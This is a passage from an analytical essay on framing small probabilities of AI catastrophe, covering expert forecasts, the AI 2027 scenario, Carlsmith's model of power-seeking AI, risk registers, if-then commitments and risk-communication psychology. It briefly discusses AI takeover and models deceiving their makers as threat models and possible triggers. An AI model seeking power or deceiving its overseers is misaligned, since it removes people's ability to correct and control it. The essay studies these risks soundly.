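| If-then commitment | Stricter safeguards once a model can help a novice build a weapon | The safeguards would be worth their cost at that point | Agree now, keep testing, and act when the trigger comes |

### From a condition to an overall probability

An overall probability is an average of the conditional ones, each weighted by how likely its condition is. If AI progress has to be either rapid or slow, then

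P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | rapid) × P(rapid) + P(catastrophe | slow) × P(slow),

where the upright bar means "given". LEAP's forecasts for 2100 are 10% given rapid progress and 2% given slow progress. Suppose, purely for illustration, that rapid progress has a 20% chance and slow progress 80%:

(10% × 0.2) + (2% × 0.8) = 2% + 1.6% = 3.6%.

With those weights, quoting only the 10% overstates the risk almost threefold, and the minimum of 83 million expected deaths should be about 30 million. Quoting only the 2% would understate the risk by almost half.

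Raising the probability of rapid progress by ten percentage points adds 0.8 points to the total. A sceptic who gives rapid progress a 5% chance gets 2.4%, and an enthusiast who gives it 80% gets 8.4%. The two could accept both of LEAP's conditional forecasts and disagree only about how fast AI will improve.

LEAP doesn't supply the weights, although it can appear to. In the panel's first wave, in 2025, the average expert's answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events, as the pseudonymous writer titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

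A predicted share of votes can differ greatly from a probability. A panellist might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect 90% of her colleagues to say it has happened if it does and 20% to say so even if it doesn't. Her best guess for the share is then (0.23 × 90%) + (0.77 × 20%), or 36%. The institute corrected its wording after titotal complained, but nobody can tell how many panellists had also misread the question.

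A separate survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), provides better weights because it did ask for probabilities and used similar scenarios. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance of being the closest match in 2030 and the moderate one 47%, which leaves 39% for the slow one. AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%.

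The institute's summary of its catastrophe forecasts gives no figure for the moderate scenario, so that risk is still missing. If it is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk by 2100 is between 3.1% and 6.9% using the economists' weights. It is between 3.8% and 7.8% using LEAP's vote shares as weights, since nothing better is available. The 3.6% from the illustration is therefore near the bottom of the plausible range, because the illustration has no moderate scenario.

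Even these ranges are rough, because they multiply one group's typical answer by another's. For example, one expert might give rapid progress a 40% chance and think it would bring a 20% risk, which contributes 8 percentage points to her total. Another might say 10% and 2%, which contributes 0.2 points. Their contributions average 4.1 points, but multiplying their average chance of rapid progress (25%) by their average risk (11%) gives only 2.75. If the people who expect rapid progress are also the most worried about it, the ranges above are too low. The institute could find out by asking each panellist for both numbers and combining them person by person.

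The weights also go out of date. The economists' survey closed in February 2026. By May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP's experts expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. During that survey, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. The panel's median forecasts of that task length for the end of the year were three to three and a half hours.

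The same experts, however, thought that full human-level AI was probably some way off. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AI can outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance by 2039. LEAP's rapid scenario also includes physical work and is set nine years earlier, so anyone who takes it literally should give it much less than 20%. The economists' 14% is easier to understand as the chance that the rapid scenario will be the least bad description of 2030.

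### When 10% is the right number

A government that plans on rapid progress should use the 10% risk, and so should a company that promises investors superhuman AI by 2030. LEAP's tenth wave covered the benefits of AI under the same scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that experts expect tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid, against 1.65 million if it is slow. A minister who claims the 1.15 million lives saved that year can't also cite the 2% risk, because that figure assumes slow progress.

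The 10% is also the right figure for a contingency plan. An emergency planner deciding what to do about a flood doesn't multiply the depth of the water by the chance of rain. But the overall probability matters when she decides how much to spend on the plan.

The conditional forecasts can't show how much safer a slowdown would make the world. Some of the gap between 10% and 2% is probably an effect of speed, since LEAP's optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But a world with rapid progress may differ in other ways too. Its governments might be in an arms race, for instance, and a law that slowed the laboratories wouldn't necessarily end it. Slowing AI down might therefore not remove all eight percentage points of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute says only that the scenarios "partially" identify the added risk.

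### Why a story feels likely

*AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, presents rapid progress as a story. A fictional American company uses AI to automate AI research, China steals one of its models, and by late 2027 the machines are far more capable than people. Readers then choose between an ending in which the company keeps racing and AI eventually kills nearly everyone, and one in which the company slows down and people survive.

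Each added detail makes a story like this less probable. "AI causes a catastrophe" covers every way that could happen, with or without a theft by China, so it is at least as likely as any version that includes the theft. People often judge the more detailed version to be more likely, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this effect on professional forecasters in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, they asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The typical answers (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for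 the invasion and suspension together. Adding a cause more than tripled the estimate. In a similar test, students estimated a 2.2% chance of a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1% chance of a California earthquake that caused such a flood.

This is probably the best evidence that a scenario can stop people from rounding down a small probability, and it is also the best reason to distrust the result. The forecasters in the invasion group had only read a reason why relations might break down, and had learned nothing about Soviet plans. Tversky and Kahneman found that far fewer people made this kind of mistake when asked how many people out of 100 fitted each description, so an official who reads a scenario might ask in how many of 100 possible futures it would come true.

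Picturing an outcome can have a similar effect. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll asked people shortly before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Carroll found the same tendency in expectations for a university football team's coming season.

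But Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, showed that the effect reverses when the outcome is hard to picture. They told students that an invented disease, "Hyposcenia-B", was spreading on campus. Some students were given familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others were given vague or internal ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who struggled to imagine the obscure ones thought they were less likely to.

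AI catastrophe could fall on either side of that line. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suspect in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that *AI 2027* falls on the wrong side. They argue that most people underestimate exponential growth, so a story that depends on it "feels" unrealistic and is easy to dismiss. They infer this from general research on growth and didn't test *AI 2027* on readers, but their argument fits the disease experiment. It suggests that a cyberattack on a hospital would make a more persuasive scenario than a superintelligence building unfamiliar machines.

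A campaigner can also raise an estimate without telling a story, by listing the ways an event could happen. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler asked students to estimate the likely causes of a randomly chosen American's death. One group put the probability of "natural causes" at 58% on average. When another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates totalled 73%. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32% to 53% when students considered accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes one at a time. The itemised figures total 126%, which is impossible for causes that can't overlap.

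More than nine in ten American deaths are natural, so itemising moved one estimate towards the truth and the other further from it. Similarly, an AI briefing that lists engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and loss of control may remind an official of dangers she had forgotten, or it may make her count one vague worry four times. The change in her estimate doesn't show which has happened.

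### Multiplying the steps

If someone puts a number on each step of a story and multiplies, the details that made it gripping start to count against it. Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He divided one kind of catastrophe by 2070 into six claims, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

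| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans ahead and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building versions that don't seek power against their makers' wishes is much harder than building tempting versions that do | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
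| That outcome counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. None of the six claims looks far-fetched, and four are more likely than not, but together they imply a 19 in 20 chance that this catastrophe doesn't happen. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points would take the total to 12%, so being ten points too cautious at each of those steps would more than halve the answer. This is the core of what Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that people avoid giving any step a probability close to 100% and forget how much success at the early steps should raise their confidence in the later ones. His example is the six stages that the election forecaster Nate Silver said in 2015 Donald Trump would have to survive to become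 the Republican nominee. At 50% each, they gave Trump a chance of about 2%. But a candidate who has survived four stages has shown that he is stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chance at the fifth is higher than 50%.

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar complaint in his review of Carlsmith's report. His own numbers for the same six claims gave a total probability of more than three-quarters. Another reviewer, the philosopher David Thorstad, arrived at about one in five million. Breaking the question into steps showed them where they disagreed but did not bring their totals closer.

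Carlsmith had guarded against part of the problem by making each probability conditional on the earlier claims, so the multiplication is correct and any error is in the inputs. But 5% may also be too low as a figure for AI in general, because the six claims describe only one route. A terrorist who uses an obedient AI to make a virus doesn't need any of the last four to be true. An official given a long chain of steps should therefore ask what other chains could lead to the same outcome, just as one given a long list of dangers should ask whether they overlap.

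### *AI 2027* in Washington

Vice President JD Vance read the scenario, as Axios' *First look* (2026) confirms. He told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat so in May 2025. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it had to, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. Some of the scenario's sympathisers were delighted that a vice president would even consider the question. Others worried that he had taken a warning about unsafe AI as a warning about losing to China. The story can be read either way because it centres on a Chinese theft, and Vance's remarks don't show that the scenario changed any decision.

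When AI 2027 was published, Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, considered 2027 the most likely single year for the key breakthroughs, but his median was 2028. The most likely year can still be more likely wrong than right, as the favourite in a race with 20 horses usually is. Late in 2025, Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now favoured "around 2030".

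Gary Marcus announced the change under the headline *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He reports that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was angry that he had been sold the scenario. Marcus had objected from the start that people were taking it too seriously and called it "a work of fiction".

A percentage would not have angered Krishnan as much. Nobody can show before the century ends that a forecast of 10% by 2100 was wrong, whereas a story with dates starts to look wrong as soon as one of them passes without the predicted event. The small revision, which moved the median from 2028 to around 2030, undermined the story's title but hardly affects the case for preparing.

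Readers who took the *AI 2027* scenario for a forecast had some excuse. Its authors had published research to support its dates, and their friends still describe it as a forecast when its predictions come true. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says that *AI 2027* "predicted" the rise of coding agents in early 2026. That post appeared on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario. It is hard to claim credit for the correct predictions and call the rest a thought experiment. However, the authors did encourage alternatives. The AI Futures Project's round-up of reactions to *AI 2027* says they had hoped others would use the scenario as a starting point for their own, and it discusses a more optimistic one.

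The two endings also work as advice. The authors have said that the slowdown ending isn't their policy recommendation, but humanity survives only in that ending, so readers could understandably choose it. Since July 2026 the project has stated its preference openly in Plan A, which Axios describes as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making laboratories more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries. Alexander's post calls it a "wish list", which makes it much harder to mistake for a forecast.

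Governments that use scenarios tend to write several at once. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five, in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off. Officials want them to be a "shared baseline" for long-term planning, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. A reader can't believe all five, so she is less likely to mistake any one for a prediction.

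### The reasonable worst case

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks to the country. For each sudden emergency, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk after highly unlikely extremes are excluded. Under internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), departments should write a "challenging yet plausible" version.

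Officials then estimate how likely that scenario is, over the next five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for deliberate attacks. They place it in one of five bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%. In the worst case for a new pandemic, half the population falls ill, and officials give this a 5% to 25% chance. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method, states that such scenarios are not predictions of what is most likely to happen.

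The conditional form makes a small probability much harder to round down. A hospital has to plan for a pandemic even though one probably won't come, and readers can still see the likelihood band next to the scenario. With the illustrative weights of 20% and 80%, LEAP's forecasts for 2030 imply a probability of about 0.26% for an AI catastrophe. That would put it in the register's second-lowest band, from 0.2% to 1%, alongside existing entries.

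But the register doesn't treat AI in this way. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026) replied for the Cabinet Office, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a "chronic" risk. The guide to the July 2026 edition still lists it as one, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Chronic risks harm a country gradually over years, and officials analyse them by a separate method. Officials do consider how AI could worsen sudden emergencies such as cyberattacks.

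Adding an AI entry might still disappoint advocates, because a method that excludes extreme scenarios could exclude one in which a tenth of humanity dies. A smaller disaster would fit the method better, such as the one that LEAP's median expert thought 62% likely by 2050. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such a disaster, if it happens at all, happens by 2031. Together these imply roughly a 16% chance within about five years, which is in the same band as the pandemic, although LEAP's event could happen anywhere in the world. Planning for the smaller disaster would be useful, but most of the expected deaths come from the much larger ones that the planners would have left out.

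### Agreeing on a trigger

An if-then commitment lets people act together without first agreeing on a probability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives its general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they aren't ready.

In his main example, the trigger is a model that can talk a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and suggests that a chance of success above 10% with the model's help would be enough to meet the trigger. Once a model reaches that point, its developer may release it only if determined users reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also store the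 model where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal it.

Karnofsky presents if-then commitments as a compromise between people who think the capability is imminent and people who think it may never arrive. A sceptic who sees a 2% chance of ever needing $1 billion of safeguards expects to pay only $20 million for them, plus the cost of the tests. Someone who thinks the capability is a year away gets safeguards he expects to need.

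Anthropic wrote such a commitment into its safety policy in 2023 and promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and laws in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that the policy had led it to build better filters against weapons advice, which it switched on in May 2025.

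The triggers were much less clear than Anthropic had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. A laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. The company applied the safeguards as a precaution, but found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for asking others to do the same.

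So officials still have to deal with probability when they decide whether the trigger has been met, even though the trigger was supposed to replace it. They have to argue about whether a model has crossed a line, rather than whether AI will cause a catastrophe. That question is easier because they can run more tests, but they may have to act on a 50% chance that the answer is yes.

Companies can also drop commitments that become hard to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with one that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and made many of its goals public but non-binding targets. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says the promises Anthropic abandoned include one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He adds that Karnofsky advocated the change. Karnofsky had warned in his 2024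 paper that voluntary promises wouldn't hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long, and had suggested an escape clause for a developer whose less careful rivals were about to overtake it. He thought the framework would eventually need regulation and probably international agreement.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a test of whether people mean what they say about triggers. It asks what commitment they would have written in 2020, and proposes a pause if AI shows deceptive behaviour or pretends to share its makers' aims. The post argues that AI models have since done these things or come close, so companies should act as if they had signed such a commitment. This argument is weak because anyone writing a trigger after the event can choose one that has already been met. But the post does identify a real danger, that officials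 who agree to act "if" something happens will have got used to it by the time it does.

The forecasts also depend on how governments respond to warnings. Some of LEAP's panellists expected early disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and others were less sure. A commitment that governments were certain to keep would therefore be a reason to lower the 10% probability.

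## What do experiments on other hazards show about presenting small probabilities?

Most framing devices, unlike if-then commitments, depend on how people react to hearing a probability. Psychologists have studied those reactions for half a century, using hazards such as car crashes, floods and chemical leaks. The psychologist Paul Slovic took part in much of this research, so the studies are less independent of one another than they may appear.

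### Insuring the farm

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, describe an earlier experiment in which people played a farming game. One of the players' many decisions was whether to insure against each of five natural hazards. The rarer hazards did more damage, so the expected loss was always $495, and insurance always cost $500:

| Chance of the hazard | Loss | Share of players who insured |
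|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $247,500 | 33% |
| 1% | $49,500 | 45% |
| 5% | $9,900 | 52% |
| 10% | $4,950 | 49% |
| 25% | $1,980 | 73% |

The largest loss would have taken a player's whole farm, yet only a third of players insured against it. Standard economic theory predicts that people will prefer to insure against ruinous losses, since they can usually absorb small ones. The five hazards had equal expected losses, but the players gave more weight to probability than to damage. That is a problem for advocates who hope that multiplying 1% by 800 million deaths will make the 1% feel serious.

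Slovic and colleagues think this happens partly because people don't like to worry about unlikely events, and partly because many people treat insurance as an investment that should pay something back. The wish for a payout has no obvious equivalent in AI policy, so the game may exaggerate how readily people would ignore an AI catastrophe.

Thresholding also occurs outside games. *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012) cites a laboratory experiment in which many people bid zero for insurance against an unlikely loss. It also says that before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, chemical companies thought such an accident too unlikely to consider. Those companies employed safety engineers, so thresholding isn't limited to amateurs.

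### Comparisons with other risks

Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, studied what people need to tell tiny risks apart. They gave participants the probability of a serious accident at a chemical plant and studied how safe the plant seemed to them. Participants barely distinguished between plants whose risks differed by orders of magnitude. They did better when given detailed scenarios for comparison, and the researchers concluded that people need "fairly rich context information" to make such judgments.

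A figure like 1 in a million means little to someone who doesn't know whether it is high or low. *Affect Risk and Decision Making* uses the term "evaluability" for how readily information evokes a good or bad feeling. The plane analogy gives too little context by this standard because it offers only one reference point, which is terrifying.

A list of several familiar risks would give more context, but the choice of risks matters a lot. LEAP's 10% forecast implies that each person has at least a 1 in 7,000 chance a year of dying in an AI catastrophe, slightly more than an American's chance of dying on the roads. An advocate could call it shocking that one new technology is as dangerous as all the country's traffic, and an opponent could reply that Americans keep driving despite the risk.

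Small probabilities are also hard to show in pictures. On a grid of human figures, a 0.08% risk appears as one coloured figure among 1,250. Designers sometimes use a "risk ladder" instead, often with a logarithmic scale where each step up is a tenfold increase. But research on risk ladders has produced inconsistent results, according to *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, and it isn't clear that people can judge relative sizes on a logarithmic scale.

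Specialists once gave firm advice about which risk comparisons to use. In 1988 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association published Covello, Slovic and Sandman's *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, a manual for plant managers who had to explain air pollution to their neighbours. It ranked comparisons by how acceptable the neighbours would find them. Comparisons of the same risk at two different times, or of a risk with an official standard, ranked highest, and comparisons of unrelated risks, such as factory fumes and cigarettes, ranked lowest.

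By this ranking, advocates would do better to compare AI with a limit written for AI and to avoid the plane comparison. Nuclear and aviation targets fall in between, because they are official standards, but for other hazards.

Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990), in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, tested the advice by asking four groups of people to judge 14 statements from the manual. The study found no correlation between these judgments and the manual's ranking, and comparisons of unrelated risks did surprisingly well. Sandman has since admitted that research didn't bear out all of the manual's "seat-of-the-pants conclusions". He stands by its warnings about the worst comparisons, which he thinks fail because they set a hazard that outrages people beside one that doesn't.

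In *What Should We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), two of whom had helped write the manual, replied that Roth and colleagues had used a single scenario, in which a plant manager prepares to address a concerned but not hostile community. The comparison of unrelated risks was also modest, since it was offered as context for the risk and not as an argument for accepting it. The test is further limited because people can find a statement acceptable without being persuaded by it.

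### The asbestos trial

Slovic and colleagues also ran an experiment in which opponents could respond. They asked 117 people to act as jurors in the trial of a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school. All the jurors learned that three years at the school raised a pupil's lifetime risk of death by 0.23 in a million, or about 1 in 4.3 million.

Some jurors also saw a table of larger risks, such as 11 in a million from eating four tablespoons of peanut butter a day and 88,000 in a million from smoking a pack of cigarettes a day for 20 years. An expert for the company used the table to argue that the asbestos was no cause for concern. Another group saw the table, the argument and a rebuttal from the school's expert.

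| What the jurors saw | Jurors | Average rating of the risk (1 to 7) | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk figure alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The figure and the comparisons | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| The figure, the comparisons and the rebuttal | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparisons made people less concerned, but the rebuttal by the school's expert cancelled the effect completely, even though the expert conceded that the risk might be very low. The expert argued that accepting one risk doesn't commit anyone to accepting a smaller one, that benefits matter, and that the children hadn't chosen to breathe asbestos.

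Critics of the plane analogy make similar points about benefits and choice. A rebuttal might be less effective against the comparisons AI safety advocates use, because these are meant to raise concern rather than lower it. But opponents are likely to reply, so an experiment that shows people a comparison without a rebuttal will probably overestimate how well the comparison works.

More than half of the jurors who saw only the bare figure convicted the company, over a risk nearly 9,000 times smaller than the 0.2% risk that most players in the farming game left uninsured. The players were deciding whether to protect themselves, whereas the jurors were deciding whether a company had put children in unreasonable danger. People may dismiss small risks that they run themselves but not small risks that a company imposes on others. If so, the public may be less inclined to dismiss a 1% risk from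 AI than advocates fear.

### One trip or a lifetime

Psychologists used seat belts to test the effect of time spans. Slovic and colleagues estimated from American travel and accident data that about 1 car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident, and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over 50 years and 40,000 trips, those rates add up to a 1% chance of a fatal accident and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury. Both sets of figures describe the same danger, but the lifetime figures are much harder to ignore.

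The 79 participants, mostly students, were recruited through the University of Oregon's newspaper. Of the 41 people who saw the per-trip figures, only 4 (about 10%) thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt. Of those who saw the lifetime figures, 39% expected to wear one more often. A law requiring seat belts or air bags had the support of 54% of the per-trip group and 78% of the lifetime group.

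The differences are large, but the groups also read opposite advice. The per-trip group read that wearing a belt was "just not necessary", and the lifetime group read that it was "quite important". So the experiment can't show whether the statistics or the advice caused the differences.

A larger test for the US government produced less clear results. In *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, Schwalm and Slovic (1982) divided 285 people into eight groups. Five groups received a radio advertisement, a television advertisement, or both, in which a narrator told drivers that one in three of them would be seriously injured over a lifetime of driving. The other three groups saw a film of crash survivors praising seat belts, a film about drunk driving, or nothing.

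A month later, 31% of those who had received both the radio and television versions reported wearing belts more often, and 3% less often. Of those who received no message, 6% reported wearing them more often and 9% less often. But 14% of those who saw the drunk-driving film also reported an increase, about the same share as in the two groups that heard the lifetime message only on radio. The groups didn't differ significantly on whether they thought accidents were too unlikely to make belts worth the inconvenience, the belief that lifetime statistics ought to change most.

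The researchers also observed belt use, which rose dramatically during the experiment, but they couldn't tie the rise to any particular message. They suspected it had more to do with the experimental situation and how they had made their observations.

A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 30 years. *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher, 2006) reports two studies in which people saw more danger when they were told the risk of flooding over a longer period, such as 30 years, rather than a single year. In a third study, photographs of flooded houses also made people see more danger.

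The effect of stating a risk over a longer period might wear off as people live through uneventful years. Six later experiments tested this by having participants decide repeatedly, with real money at stake, and see the results. The effect was no smaller than before. Because participants had something to lose, these results make time span one of the better-supported framing devices.

Advocates of AI policy can easily use a long period, because LEAP's experts already gave long-range forecasts. The 10% by 2100 is equivalent to about 1 in 700 a year, or 1 in 260,000 a day, and the daily figure would alarm a minister much less. But a long period can also make a risk seem remote. *High Stakes Decision Making* lists an excessive focus on short time horizons among the common failings of decision makers. Drivers expect to live through most of a lifetime of driving, but a minister may see a catastrophe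 in the 2090s as someone else's problem.

### People instead of percentages

In 1997 the psychologist Kimihiko Yamagishi reported that people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 out of every 10,000 people than when they read that it killed 24.14 out of every 100. The second risk is almost twice as large, but the first is stated as a larger number of deaths. Yamagishi found the same pattern for ten other causes of death, and again in a second experiment.

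Professionals are also susceptible to such effects. In a 2000 study by Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor, forensic psychologists and psychiatrists considered whether to discharge a fictional mental patient. When told that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit an act of violence, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with 21% when told that patients like him had a 20% chance of doing so. The participants were experts making the kind of decision they made at work, so they resemble government officials more closely than students do.

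The probable explanation is that "20 out of every 100" makes people picture 20 violent patients, whereas "20%" doesn't make them picture anyone. *Affect Risk and Decision Making* describes the general process, in which people attach good or bad feelings to mental images and consult those feelings when making judgments.

AI catastrophe has no equivalent of 100 similar patients. The closest substitute is to say that it happens in 5 out of 100 possible futures, but then listeners have to picture worlds instead of people. Since counts also reduce the conjunction fallacy, a count of futures might make an official both more logical and more alarmed, and it would be hard to tell how much of the alarm was mistaken.

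Death tolls are less effective than one might expect because concern grows much more slowly than the number of victims, an effect Slovic calls "psychic numbing". In a 1997 experiment he ran with David Fetherstonhaugh and others, people said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer rose from 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk from a disease to 100,000 when 290,000 were at risk.

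This could be a problem for campaigners who rely on expected deaths. If a law cut LEAP's 10% to 9.5%, the 4 million expected lives saved would be only 0.05% of the eight billion people at risk. A campaigner who mentions all eight billion may make the law seem insignificant.

Charities often try to overcome numbing by telling one person's story. In 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic reported that people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, a poor girl in Mali, and $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger in Africa. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the study with about 1,000 people in 2023, they found no such difference. AI catastrophe also has no victim yet whose story could be told.

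### Fear

Slovic and colleagues doubted in 1978 that frightening drivers would make them wear seat belts, arguing that lurid descriptions of a crash achieve little if people think one is virtually impossible. They also quoted a 1969 review by the psychologist Kenneth Higbee, who suggested that worse outcomes may seem less likely. For example, people can believe that not brushing their teeth will give them cavities, but not that it will make them go blind. That would be another reason for advocates to warn about a cyberattack on a hospital instead of extinction.

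A later meta-analysis, published by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues in 2015, found more support for frightening messages. It combined 127 articles, with 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. Compared with milder messages or none, frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. At that effect size, the typical person who received the frightening message would be more persuaded than about 61% of those who didn't. The researchers found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired.

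Frightening messages worked better when they also told people they could do something effective about the threat, although they had some effect without this. They also worked better for one-time actions than for habits. Both findings suggest that an advocate should attach a warning about AI to a particular bill or treaty. But writing to a senator does very little to make AI safe, even though it is a one-time action like getting a vaccination, which protects the patient at once. A minister who expects China to keep developing AI regardless may feel almost as powerless as the voter writing that letter.

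Fear can also cause probability neglect. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* recounts an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which people imagined facing a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock". The median person would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20, the amounts were $1 and $18. People cared much more about a 1% chance of the shock than a 1% chance of the loss, but with the shock they cared much less whether the chance was 1% or 99%.

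Heard and Rakow found a similar tendency in two studies with 85 and 100 people (*Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks*). People saw identical statistics about two scenarios and were less sensitive to the probabilities in the more upsetting one.

### From seat belts to AI

The people in these experiments had little reason to doubt the numbers. The Oregon students' seat-belt figures, for example, came from national records of trips and accidents. But an official who hears that AI has a 5% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 can reasonably ask where the 5% came from. The asbestos trial, the experiment in which the framing stopped working, came closest to including a dispute over the numbers, because the school's expert complained that an average reading could hide higher peaks.

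Personal experience also affects how people respond to small risks. Slovic and colleagues pointed out that every safe trip rewards a driver for not wearing a seat belt. They thought people reacted more strongly to nuclear power because they had no personal experience of its safety and learned about it from news reports of breakdowns. AI resembles both cases, because people read about its dangers in the news but also use chatbots every day without coming to harm.

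The precautions in these studies also required little sacrifice. Fastening a belt takes a few seconds and insurance costs a modest premium, whereas delaying advanced AI could mean giving up new medicines and a great deal of money. A message that barely persuades someone to buckle up may therefore be far too weak to change a government's policy.

For people who want laws, the most relevant seat-belt result is probably the gap between 54% and 78% in support for compulsory protection, though the opposing advice may explain some of it. American belt use eventually rose from about 11% around 1980 to more than 90%, mainly because states made belts compulsory, starting with New York in 1984. Slovic and colleagues had warned that strictly enforced laws or automatic devices such as air bags might be the only way to protect most motorists.

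They had also noticed that a driver thinks about one trip, which will almost certainly end safely, while a safety official thinks about billions of trips and knows that thousands of people will die. But an official considering an AI catastrophe has only one world to think about, and the catastrophe probably won't happen. The official therefore has much the same reason for ignoring it as a driver has for not wearing a seat belt.

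## Which messages about AI catastrophe persuade the public?

Voters may punish elected officials for ignoring a remote danger, which gives officials a reason to act that drivers lack. But lobbyists and political insiders mostly decide issues that voters don't consider important, and Trippenbach and colleagues argue that AI has been such an issue.

No published experiment appears to have compared the main framing devices for AI. Such an experiment would present LEAP's 5% by 2050 to some people as a plane that may crash, and to others as expected deaths, a multiple of a safety target or a conditional forecast. Without one, any claim that one device persuades better than another, or better than the bare percentage, is a guess based on other evidence. Researchers have instead tested which subjects, messengers and events make people worry about AI.

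### Jobs, children and extinction

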